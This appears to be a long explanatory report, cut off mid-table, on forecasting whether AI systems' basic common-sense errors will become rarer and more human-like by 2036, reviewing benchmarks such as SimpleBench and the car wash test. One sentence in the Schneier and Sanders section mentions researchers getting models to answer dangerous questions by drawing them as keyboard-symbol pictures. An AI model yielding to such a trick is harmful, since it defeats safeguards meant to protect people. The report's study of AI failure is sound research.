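# Forecasting whether AI's characteristic mistakes will become rarer and more human-like by 2036

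## The question and the mistakes it is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions in ordinary language can write working software and solve competition mathematics, yet they sometimes fail at things that almost any adult gets right. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". This plan fails because the car would still be at home. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that answer among several hundred test runs early in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged", because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

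These failures had not disappeared by the autumn of 2026. The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (2026) collects reactions to a September clip in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, struggles to spell the word. People share clips like this because they are funny. The clip shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does, and most of what circulates on this subject has the same limitation.

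Forecasting what will happen to such mistakes by 2036 involves two questions. The first is how often AI systems will get wrong what nearly everybody gets right. The second is whether the errors that remain will resemble the errors people make. Errors can become rarer without becoming more human-like. Suppose a system gets 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong, and 60 of those also trip up many people. Its successor gets only 20 wrong, and just 5 of those trip up many people. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the share of errors that a person might also have made has fallen from 60% to 25%.

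### How a model learns and answers

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text, adds it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, argues from this fact that a model can get a question wrong when that kind of question is new to it.

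Developers build such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples of text and other content to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units, known as weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the raw predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers train it on chosen examples, reward the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and reward correct answers in mathematics and programming. No one writes down a rule that a car has to be there to be washed. The model has to learn that from its examples and apply it at the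 right moment.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. It makes basic mistakes of its own, such as miscounting the objects in a scene.

Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation, drove most of the progress of the past decade. The computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Larger models do better on a wide range of tests, but their average score can rise while a particular silly error persists, so the effect of scaling on characteristic mistakes needs separate evidence.

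More recently, developers have got large gains from letting a model work for longer before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought", before giving a reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then justified the answer line by line, even while noting that sugar cubes are white. A reasoning model went through the clues, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. The amount of intermediate text a model writes is called its reasoning effort, and many products let the user adjust it. More reasoning effort does not always improve the answer, because chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive.

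The sugar cube is worth remembering for another reason. The wrong answer came with a fluent justification and no hint of doubt.

### Schneier and Sanders's account

That combination of error and confidence is central to *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Schneier, a security specialist, and Sanders, a data scientist, argued there (2025) that AI errors are set apart more by their weirdness than by their number or the harm they do.

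On their account, human errors follow patterns that we learn from living among other people. Errors occur at the edges of what someone knows, and they cluster, so a person who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others. They become more frequent with fatigue and distraction. People also often signal their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus will tend to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Societies have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on and count the instruments after the operation.

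Errors by language models, they wrote, show none of this. They occur at seemingly random times and are spread evenly over topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A model expresses as much confidence when it is absurdly wrong as when it is right. Even if a model seems to understand what makes a product profitable, a business user can't be sure it won't make a mistake about what money is.

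Schneier and Sanders drew two research directions from this. Engineers could build models whose mistakes are more human-like, for instance by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily in training. Or they could build new systems to catch the mistakes that models actually make. One such method is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, a repetition no human expert would tolerate. Making a model double-check its work also helps somewhat, though it can invent a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer. United Nations University, restating the essay, explains that human-like mistakes are appealing because existing safeguards would catch them more easily.

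The essay argues from examples, without counts, and acknowledges that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks. Small changes in wording swing both a model's answers and the results of opinion polls. Models guess familiar place names such as "America" too readily, much as people favor whatever comes to mind first. But some researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard symbols, a trick no person would fall for.

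So the account is best read as a set of claims from January 2025 that researchers can test. They can measure whether a model's errors are scattered or concentrated in certain kinds of question, whether the errors fall on questions that people also miss (using a statistic called error consistency), and whether they come without warning.

There is already some evidence on warning signs, and it suggests that the essay overstated a real problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, asked models to rate the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings correlated only weakly with success (−0.185). Accuracy was about 67% on both the easiest-rated and the next-easiest quarter of tasks, 59% on the third quarter and 38% on the hardest. The ratings therefore picked out the hardest tasks but did little to predict success on the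 rest. A difficulty rating is different from the tone of an answer, but a checker could make some use of it.

Dutch word puzzles give a smaller illustration. In *The Shared Word* (2026), the best human solver left 47 answers blank because they had nothing they thought good enough to write down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol left 17 and 7 blank, mostly because they looped through the same candidates until they reached their text limit. When the human or either model gave a wrong answer, it usually fitted one or two of the clues and failed on the others. The human and the models therefore made similar errors but gave different warning signs when they were stuck.

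### Four outcomes and the people who check

Frequency and likeness together give four possible outcomes for 2036.

| | Remaining errors are more human-like | Remaining errors are no more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes become rarer | Familiar checks suit the errors, but checker and model may share blind spots | Long runs of good answers, then an absurd one that nobody was looking for |
| Mistakes stay as common | Plenty to correct, mostly in places a checker can guess | Every answer needs a look |

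The practical effect of these mistakes depends on how people respond to a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Frequent false alarms, by contrast, lead people to ignore a useful aid. Ideally, a person's trust matches the machine's reliability, but that is difficult when the failures follow no pattern the person can learn.

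If mistakes became rarer but stayed strange, most users would be better off, but checking answers would become harder. Someone who has read a thousand sound answers has little reason to read the next one closely, and no topic stands out as the place to look for errors. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people guess where a model will succeed after seeing it get other questions right or wrong. It collected 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not match their expectations. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because good performance in one area encouraged trust in another where it was not justified. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same problem can arise with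 any system that is good enough to inspire trust and uneven enough for that trust to be misplaced. Random spot checks would help, and so would asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the model's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance.

If AI mistakes become rarer and more human-like, proofreading, second opinions and audits should work on AI output roughly as they work on ours. But human-like mistakes could also pose a serious problem for checking, because a second reader is useful when their errors differ from the first's. Suppose a model gets 5% of items wrong and a checker, working alone, would also get 5% wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both get 0.25% of items wrong. If they err on the same items, both get 5% wrong and the checker catches nothing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related argument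 that, in research produced by AI agents, the errors left after human review will resemble those that humans miss, and that the agents can produce much more work for humans to review. "Human-like" therefore covers two properties with opposite effects. Errors are easier to find when they cluster and come with signs of doubt, but harder to find when they fall on the same items the checker would get wrong.

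If mistakes stay as common but become more human-like, checkers would still be busy but would know where to look. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports results from AI-assisted social science that fit this picture. A workflow with human checkpoints improved reliability most on a historical population dataset with little published literature and unfamiliar conventions, where a model would be expected to be weakest. Checkers can concentrate their effort this way only if the weak places are predictable. Many errors still occurred, but the workflow stopped more of them from getting through. Its designers do not claim to have made the research fully reliable.

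In the remaining case, AI's mistakes become neither rarer nor more human-like. For this case, Schneier and Sanders advised confining AI systems to decisions that suit their actual abilities. People would probably remain wary because they would still see many strange mistakes.

### What counts as a characteristic mistake

Forecasting how often AI systems will make characteristic mistakes requires a definition that lets two people agree on whether an answer contains one. A characteristic mistake is an error by an AI system on a question that nearly all attentive adults get right. "Nearly all" can mean 95%, and "attentive" can mean that the person reads the language well, has time to answer and passes a few planted check questions. The human baseline is the accuracy of such a group on a test.

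Testing an item on a small group leaves its true pass rate uncertain. If all 20 people in a group get an item right, the true pass rate could still be as low as 86%, because at that rate a group of 20 would all answer correctly about one time in twenty. Ruling out a pass rate below 95% with the same confidence takes 59 people, all answering correctly.

By this rule, some famous items are not yet confirmed. When Wunderlich had the car wash question put to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose to drive. He remarked that they had "two buttons and no time to think", and an attentive panel would very likely do better, but the 95% still has to be established. The result also shows that some people in a hurry make the same error that made the models look ridiculous. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) sets out sensible criteria for writing items: an average adult should answer within seconds, the question should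 contain one specific trap, and the right answer should not be a matter of opinion. One item describes a boat in need of repair and a dock 100 metres along the shore, and asks whether to walk or sail. Tang concedes that the test has no formal human baseline, so its 100 questions are good candidates but still unconfirmed.

Four other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with a characteristic mistake.

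Some mistakes come from a gap in knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. That is a real shortcoming, but most adults outside Ethiopia would also do badly on the Ethiopian questions. In the boat example, Tang argues, the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. Asking the model separately whether a boat has to be at the dock for the repair would test this. If it answers yes and still recommends walking, the mistake does not come from a gap in its knowledge.

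Another category is invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations, such as citations to articles that do not exist or made-up details of somebody's life. An attentive adult usually cannot tell that these are false without looking them up. The categories overlap a little. For example, goat-eating cabbages are invented, but they also count as a characteristic mistake because nearly every adult would reject them.

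People argue most about misread questions. Some who saw the models fail the car wash question blamed the question itself, and one called it a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky of IBM, in the same article as Hay, described such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what the user intends, and noted that a model which always asked "What do you mean?" would drive people crazy. The 95% rule settles most of these disputes without a theory of what users intend. If attentive people split between two readings, the item is dropped as ambiguous. If they agree on what the question means, the model should have understood it that way too.

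The last kind of task is hard for people, and includes the Dutch puzzles and the economics exam. These tasks have no bearing on how often AI makes its characteristic mistakes, but we need them to forecast how human-like its mistakes will be. Attentive people hardly ever fail the easy items, so those items alone provide too few human errors to compare with a model's. The comparison therefore has to include everything a system still gets wrong.

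### Error rates and total errors

"How often" can mean several things. The simplest is the error rate per item, which is the share of items or attempts that a system gets wrong on a stated test. This rate depends on the test. Tang wrote questions to exploit known weaknesses in models, so failing a fifth of them does not mean failing a fifth of what people ordinarily ask.

The rate per item also doesn't show whether the same items fail every time. An error is systematic if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked, and random if it errs only some of the time. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer can correct random errors but not systematic ones. Tang separated accuracy, the share of all attempts that succeed, from consistency, the share of questions that a model gets right on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored 80.3% for accuracy and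 74.0% for consistency, so it got some questions right only some of the time. (Tang mentions ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model for 100 questions, and the published percentages fit three runs. Ten runs would have been a stricter test and could only have widened the gap.) All eight models failed the same three questions on every run.

The next measure is the rate of mistakes per completed task. AI agents, which carry out jobs over many steps, can fail at a whole job because of one slip. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of completing n steps without a slip is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for a task of 100 steps, so 63% of such tasks contain at least one slip. At a 0.1% error rate, only about 10% do. But if people respond to the improvement by giving agents tasks of 1,000 steps, the share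 returns to 63%, so someone who uses better systems for longer jobs could truthfully report no improvement. Real agents notice and repair some of their slips, and slips are seldom independent, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size.

Finally, there is the total number of errors in use, which is the rate multiplied by the amount of use. If AI systems give a billion answers a day and one in 100 contains a characteristic mistake, they make 10 million such mistakes a day. If by 2036 the rate has fallen tenfold, to one in 1,000, and use has grown twentyfold, to 20 billion answers a day, the total will have doubled to 20 million. Someone who asks as many questions as before will meet a tenth as many mistakes, while a regulator who receives complaints from the whole population will see twice as many. A forecast of frequency covers only the rate, so forecasting the total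 also requires a forecast of use.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, can produce a large number of errors even as their error rate falls. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, examined 4,326 searches and found 85% of the answers correct with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. The technology site TechSpot dates those results to October and the following February, and calculates that with about 5 trillion searches a year and one answer in ten wrong, users could see more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That figure assumes every search produces an Overview, so it is an upper limit. Oumi also relied on AI tools to grade the answers, and Google says the study has "serious holes". Even if Oumi's percentages are right, a two-thirds increase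 in use would cancel out the fall from 15% to 9% wrong. Oumi counted factual errors, most of which a reader would have to look up, and nobody knows how many of them an attentive adult would have caught at a glance.

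## Tracking failures on common-sense questions in text

The most direct way to find out whether AI systems are making fewer characteristic mistakes is to give successive models the same questions, with the same instructions, number of attempts and marking, and compare the scores. A better model should score higher, but a newer model can also score higher because the questions were in its training data, or because someone chose questions that older models had failed. A forecaster has to estimate how much of the rise comes from better models.

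Researchers built such tests long before chatbots became popular. Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, depend on an ambiguous pronoun. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the reader must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. HellaSwag (2019) gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations. PIQA, from the same year, gives a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white, and two ways of doing it. By 2019, specially trained models got about 90% of Winograd schemas right, close to the human score. GPT-4 matched the human score of about 95% on HellaSwag in 2023. People also score about 95% on PIQA, and models had reached about 90% by 2021.

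Critics suspected that models could get many of these answers from word associations without working out the situation. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could score well on a broad exam and still do poorly on a few simple puzzles about siblings and friends. On MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82%. On the puzzles, GPT-4o got more than 30% right and GPT-4o mini less than 10%.

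### The sibling problem

In the basic puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues changed the numbers, kept the wording almost the same, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

When asked how many sisters Alice's brother has, GPT-4 was right nearly every time if Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong if she had four sisters and one brother. Anyone who can solve one version can solve the other, so an average of GPT-4's two scores would be misleading.

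Across four sets of numbers and three styles of instruction, GPT-4o averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most of the other models stayed below 20%, and Cohere's Command R+ never got it right. But most models could answer the separate parts of the puzzle, such as how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total, nearly every time, whatever the numbers. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised the average on the original puzzle, but accuracy still swung between versions. Taking the majority of several answers wouldn't have helped on the versions models did badly on either, because their most common answer was the same wrong number, which leaves Alice out.

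Newer models do better, but less consistently than their averages suggest. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, solved the original puzzle and a much harder one about cousins almost every time. On a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, its success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80% when a single number changed. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to train reasoning models, used a version about friends and found that medium-sized reasoning models comfortably beat the largest conventional ones on average. But the success rates of "distilled" models, which learn from a stronger model's worked answers, still varied widely when the numbers changed.

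A trend in scores can be misleading if the test contains only one version of each question. A new model can gain or lose points because it happens to do well or badly with the particular numbers used. Testing several versions of each question would show whether the model has learned to solve the problem.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents a test with a longer record of scores. Its questions cover space and time, social situations, and misleading wording, and people need only a high-school education to answer them. In one public sample question, part of which appears in *eval_data list* on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, someone puts ice cubes into a pan minute by minute. The test-taker has enough numbers to work out how many cubes went in, but must say how many whole cubes are left. The arithmetic is a distraction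 because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg, so the cubes melt.

*SimpleBench*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results, describes how the test is run. There are 213 questions with six options each. Every model answers the whole set five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and pick "the most realistic answer". Ordinary users don't usually give that hint, so the scores measure how well a model does with extra guidance. The average also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time.

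The table below lists the models that set a new record from June 2024 onwards, by release date. The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard. The two later scores come from Doroshenko, whose newsletter reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable had overtaken Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Released | Score | Wrong answers out of 213 |
|---|---|---|---|
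| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% | 154 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | February 2025 | 46.4% | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | March 2025 | 51.6% | 103 |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 53.1% | 100 |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 58.8% | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | June 2025 | 62.4% | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% | 50 |
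| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 79.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable | June 2026 | 81.9% | 39 |
| *Nine people* | | *83.7%* | *35* |

In two years, the number of wrong answers by the best model fell from about 154 to 39. But the gain from one best model to the next can be small. Claude Fable answered only about five more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A table of record holders also leaves out releases that didn't improve on earlier models. GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, below the 56.7% of its predecessor, GPT-5. The finished version of o1 scored 40.1% at high reasoning effort, slightly less than the preview. The median model on the November 2025 leaderboard scored 34.5%, less than half the leader's score, although that list included models more than a year old. Record scores are the right series for forecasting what AI can do at its best, but a forecast of how often people will encounter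 these mistakes should use the models people actually use, including cheaper ones.

Guessing at random among six options would get 16.7% right. At the bottom of the leaderboard, GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is too far below that to be a likely accident. The model was being drawn to wrong options. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about what guessing would produce, although a model can also reach that score by solving some questions and falling for trap answers on others.

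The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison between models. According to SimpleBench's early project page, English-speaking people, including "smart highschoolers", could score over 90%. Nine people then averaged 83.7%. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because some people are better at trick questions than others, so answers from the same person tend to be correlated. Claude Fable's shortfall of 1.8 points is well within that margin.

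Tabbit also lists newer scores from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September 2026: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 86.5% and 83.6% for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Tabbit labels its figures unverified because it couldn't recheck the original source. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site names Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and Epoch AI's description gives no score for Fable 5.1. The table therefore omits the newer scores. If they are right, the best models have just passed the human average, but that average comes from only nine people, which is too few to be sure.

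The human average of 83.7% also suggests that some SimpleBench questions don't meet the 95% rule for characteristic mistakes, because people would average at least 95% if they all did. If the baseline is accurate, at least 12% of the questions fall short, and the true share could be much higher. SimpleBench therefore measures both characteristic mistakes and mistakes on questions that many people also find tricky. A model that matched the human average could still be getting some of the easiest questions wrong.

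This could be fixed at moderate cost. Sixty attentive people would have to answer every question, and the questions that nearly all of them got right would form a separate series. The project could also re-mark old models' answers on that smaller set, if it kept them.

### The car wash test

The car wash test instead uses one question and many models. In February 2026 Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. He made them choose one option and explain why, and gave them no other instructions. Eleven chose to drive and 42 to walk.

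He then repeated the question ten times for each model. Only five always chose to drive: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok-4. Another 15 did so some of the time, and 33 never did. The overall success rate hardly changed. In the single run, 11 of 53 answers were right, or 21%, and his figures for the repeated runs add up to 106 out of 530, or 20%. Wunderlich nevertheless concluded that the results "got worse" with repetition. Repetition did change which models did well. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed the single run and then succeeded six times out of ten. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, passed the single run by arguing that walking pollutes more than driving because walkers need food. In the repeated runs, it gave much the same argument all ten times but concluded each time that the user should walk.

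So one run is a poor guide to a single model, though it can be a fair guide to a large group of models. Even ten right answers out of ten leave a good deal of doubt, because a model that fails one time in four would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

The results do not show steady progress either. GPT-5 correctly chose to drive seven times out of ten, but OpenAI's later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

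The question is harder to classify because over a quarter of the 10,000 people in the control group chose "walk", while 71.5% chose to drive. With a group this large, chance can account for less than one percentage point in either direction. Wunderlich wrote that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but his results show seven models scoring above 71.5%, so the number should be 46.

Carelessness might explain the wrong answers in the poll. Suppose that 95% of careful readers chose "drive" and careless readers answered at random. Then slightly more than half of the 10,000 respondents would have to have been careless. If careless readers instead noticed only the short distance and all chose "walk", about a quarter would be enough. That much carelessness is plausible in an online poll without attention checks, but nobody has shown that it happened, so failing the car wash question is still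 unconfirmed as a characteristic AI mistake.

Results on the car wash question can vary with the set-up. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) placed the car wash 100 metres away, worded the question in six ways and measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. Six of the models leaned towards walking on all six wordings, mostly because the distance influenced them more than the goal did. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, leaned towards driving every time, yet in Wunderlich's test it chose to drive only once in ten runs. The two tests differed in distance, wording and method of measurement, any of which could explain the reversal. A different result from newer models could therefore be read as progress only if the rerun copied the original set-up exactly.

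The closest evidence on later models comes from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 1,145 related requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that invite calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not provide a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten, scored 44.5% on this broader set.

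### Questions picked because models fail them

Wu and colleagues say their test of questions with a hidden catch is meant to expose weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail this way in everyday use. While building it, they had a strong model try each question. If the model spotted the catch straight away, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. The final selection favoured questions that produced the most serious failures, so the best models' failure rate of nearly half does not apply to all questions with a hidden catch.

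Picking questions this way makes current models look worse than they are in ordinary use. It also makes their successors look better by comparison, which is a bigger problem for a forecast. Suppose a model gets a random fifth of 1,000 easy questions wrong, and no question is harder for it than any other. A tester keeps only the 200 it got wrong. If the same model answers those 200 again, it will get about 160 right, so its score will rise from 0% to 80% even though the model hasn't improved.

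Real errors are less random than this. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again won't raise its score. The effect would have been small for most models in the car wash test, which never got the question right, but large for the 15 of 53 that got it right only some of the time. A tester can remove most of the distortion by choosing questions after one set of runs, discarding those runs, and starting the series with a new set.

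When developers fix the weaknesses of one generation of models, the next may have different ones, and fresh runs of a test made from old failures will not detect them. The test's error rate can fall close to zero while people keep finding new absurd mistakes.

### When a question becomes famous

Contamination adds to the apparent progress, and the sibling problem is an unusually clear example. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the following month, and it got three of the four standard versions right every time, which no earlier model had done. The researchers then tried a closely related puzzle they had not yet published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother. The model's success rate dropped sharply and again varied with the numbers used in the puzzle.

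This pattern does not prove that Anthropic trained the model on the puzzle, and a month is a short time for a new question to get into a model's training data. But the researchers showed that training could produce the same pattern. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that almost never solved the puzzle, on examples made from the published wording. It became nearly perfect on most of the familiar versions but stayed poor on the one about Alice and Bob.

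The car wash question is now at least as exposed. Since February 2026 it has appeared in news articles, videos and research papers, usually with the right answer. A model released in 2027 that answers "drive" may have been trained on that answer. Tang's question about sailing to a dock for boat repairs has the same structure, so a model that gets the car question right but the boat question wrong has probably learned the example without the principle. But the boat question is public too, so testers need unpublished variants of a famous question and must replace them once they are published.

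SimpleBench's early project page describes its questions as "fully private" to keep them out of models' training data, and the project has since released only a sample. Its record is therefore more trustworthy than that of a test whose answers anyone can download. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the project has to send the questions there five times and rely on the company not to train on them. Developers can also train their models on the public sample and imitations of it, which would improve scores on this style of trick question more than it would improve common sense in general.

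### Testing with new questions

A refreshed test, for which people write new questions for each generation of models, avoids some of these problems. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) could serve as the first round of one. In October 2025 the researchers asked students in a graduate AI course for five questions each that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They received about 287, removed duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models, and kept 235. Just under half use only text, and many of these require exact work with letters and words, simple logic or arithmetic.

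Each model answered the text questions four times at medium reasoning effort. Another model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 96.6% of a sample of written answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 78.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0%. Google's scores rose from 60.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 108 text questions, each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the 0.7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to show which is better.

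GPT-5 got seven of the ten questions right, although OpenAI had released it two months before the students wrote them and the students were looking for questions that current chatbots failed. Some of their examples were probably questions that a chatbot usually answered correctly but happened to get wrong, and others may have defeated one chatbot but not its rivals. Part of the apparently low failure rate therefore comes from how the students selected the questions, and this effect was present before any newer model was released.

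The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is more convincing, because both answered the same questions under the same conditions. The most useful evidence is the share of questions that a model got wrong on all four attempts, since bad luck explains few of these. That share fell from about 18% for GPT-5 to 10% for GPT-5.5. The overall error rate fell only slightly faster, from 29% to 16%, so the newer model corrected consistent mistakes as well as occasional ones. Progress in this family came in steps. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 on these questions, and on the other tests the versions just after GPT-5 also did no better or did worse.

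New questions can also show how far models have adapted to the old ones. Santelmo and colleagues compared their results with a widely used index of ten established tests. Models that did well on the index usually did well on the students' questions too, so the questions measure something more general than skill at odd tricks. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse than closed commercial models with similar index scores. The researchers cautiously suggest that this may be because some developers have tuned their models to the popular tests.

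The test has weaknesses. The students aimed the questions mainly at two chatbots, so the questions may reflect those systems' particular faults. Nobody gave the questions to a group of ordinary adults, and some, such as a Sudoku puzzle, are easy only in that a patient person will solve them eventually. The students also wrote the questions only once, and now that the questions and answers are on Hugging Face, scores on *Blind-Spots-Bench* will gradually mean less.

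Someone would have to repeat the exercise every year or two, with new writers and the same instructions, to turn it into a refreshed series. Scores from different rounds would not be comparable by themselves, because each round would collect whatever that year's models got wrong. A better measure is the share of easy questions the writers try that the models fail. If the writers find one failure for every 20 easy questions in 2026 and one for every 60 in 2028, the failure rate on questions that people think up has fallen from 5% to 1.7%, even if the collected failures look just as silly as before. This measure requires the writers to record every question they try, including those the models answer correctly, and a panel to confirm that 95% of attentive adults get them right.

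Writers will also get better at finding weak spots as they learn from each other, which would hide some of the progress. Running a few old models on every new round would correct for that. If the 2026 model used to fail one in 20 questions but fails one in 12 of those written in 2028, the new questions are harder. The 2028 model's failure rate of one in 60 is then a fivefold improvement instead of a threefold one. This method requires access to old models, which companies regularly withdraw. Open-weight models are the safest choice because anyone can keep a copy.

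## Tracking failures at seeing and predicting physical events

The car wash question gives a model all the facts it needs in words, namely that there is a car, a car wash and 50 metres between them. Someone standing in the street would first have to see the car and the car wash and judge the distance. A text score doesn't measure that part of physical reasoning, so a model that has stopped making silly mistakes on text questions may still make them with a photograph or a video.

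To work out a physical event from pictures, a system has to perceive what is in the scene, represent where things are relative to each other, and predict what will happen next. An error at any of these stages can make the answer wrong. If a system gets perception right 98% of the time, layout 90% and prediction 70%, and errors at each stage are independent, it will get all three right about 62% of the time. Perfect perception would raise that only to 63%, so a forecaster needs to know which stage is improving.

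### Describing what is in a picture

The longest record covers errors in perception. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine vision-language models from 2017 to 2025. They began the work in 2019, and some of the early models no longer run on current machines, so repeating the comparison from scratch would be hard.

Four of the models (UDC, M2M, OSCAR and OFA) came before general-purpose chatbots that accept images. The other five are GPT-4, an early Gemini, a 2024 OpenAI model labeled GPT4-o1 in the paper, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each model described 200 images. Half came at random from MS-COCO, a standard collection of mostly simple photographs. The other half were film stills, which ten research assistants chose because understanding them takes some knowledge of how people behave. In one still, a boy laughs and yelps as a nurse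 gives him a vaccine. The 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man."

For comparison, the researchers collected 20 descriptions of each image from online workers. Another 50 workers each saw an image with five of its descriptions, plus two decoys from other images to catch inattentive voters, and picked the best. The description with the most votes became the reference. To score a model's sentence, the researchers turned it and the reference into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how closely the two pointed in the same direction. On three of the early models, these scores agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with each other.

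The early models did about as well as the human descriptions with the fewest votes on the MS-COCO photographs, but much worse than them on the film stills. All five newer models came close to the best human descriptions on both sets. Film stills circulate online, so the newer models' training data might have included them, but these models did about as well on 100 other images that the laboratory had never posted.

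Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the errors into five types by hand. The early models all contained a component that draws boxes around objects and names them, so the researchers could tell from its output whether a model had missed or misnamed an object. Companies don't disclose how the newer models work internally. For those, the researchers picked out images where a model's description differed from the human ones and asked the model questions, such as whether a person standing next to a wall was holding anything.

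| Error type | How the researchers identified it in newer models | From early to newer models | Average similarity to the reference when present |
|---|---|---|---|
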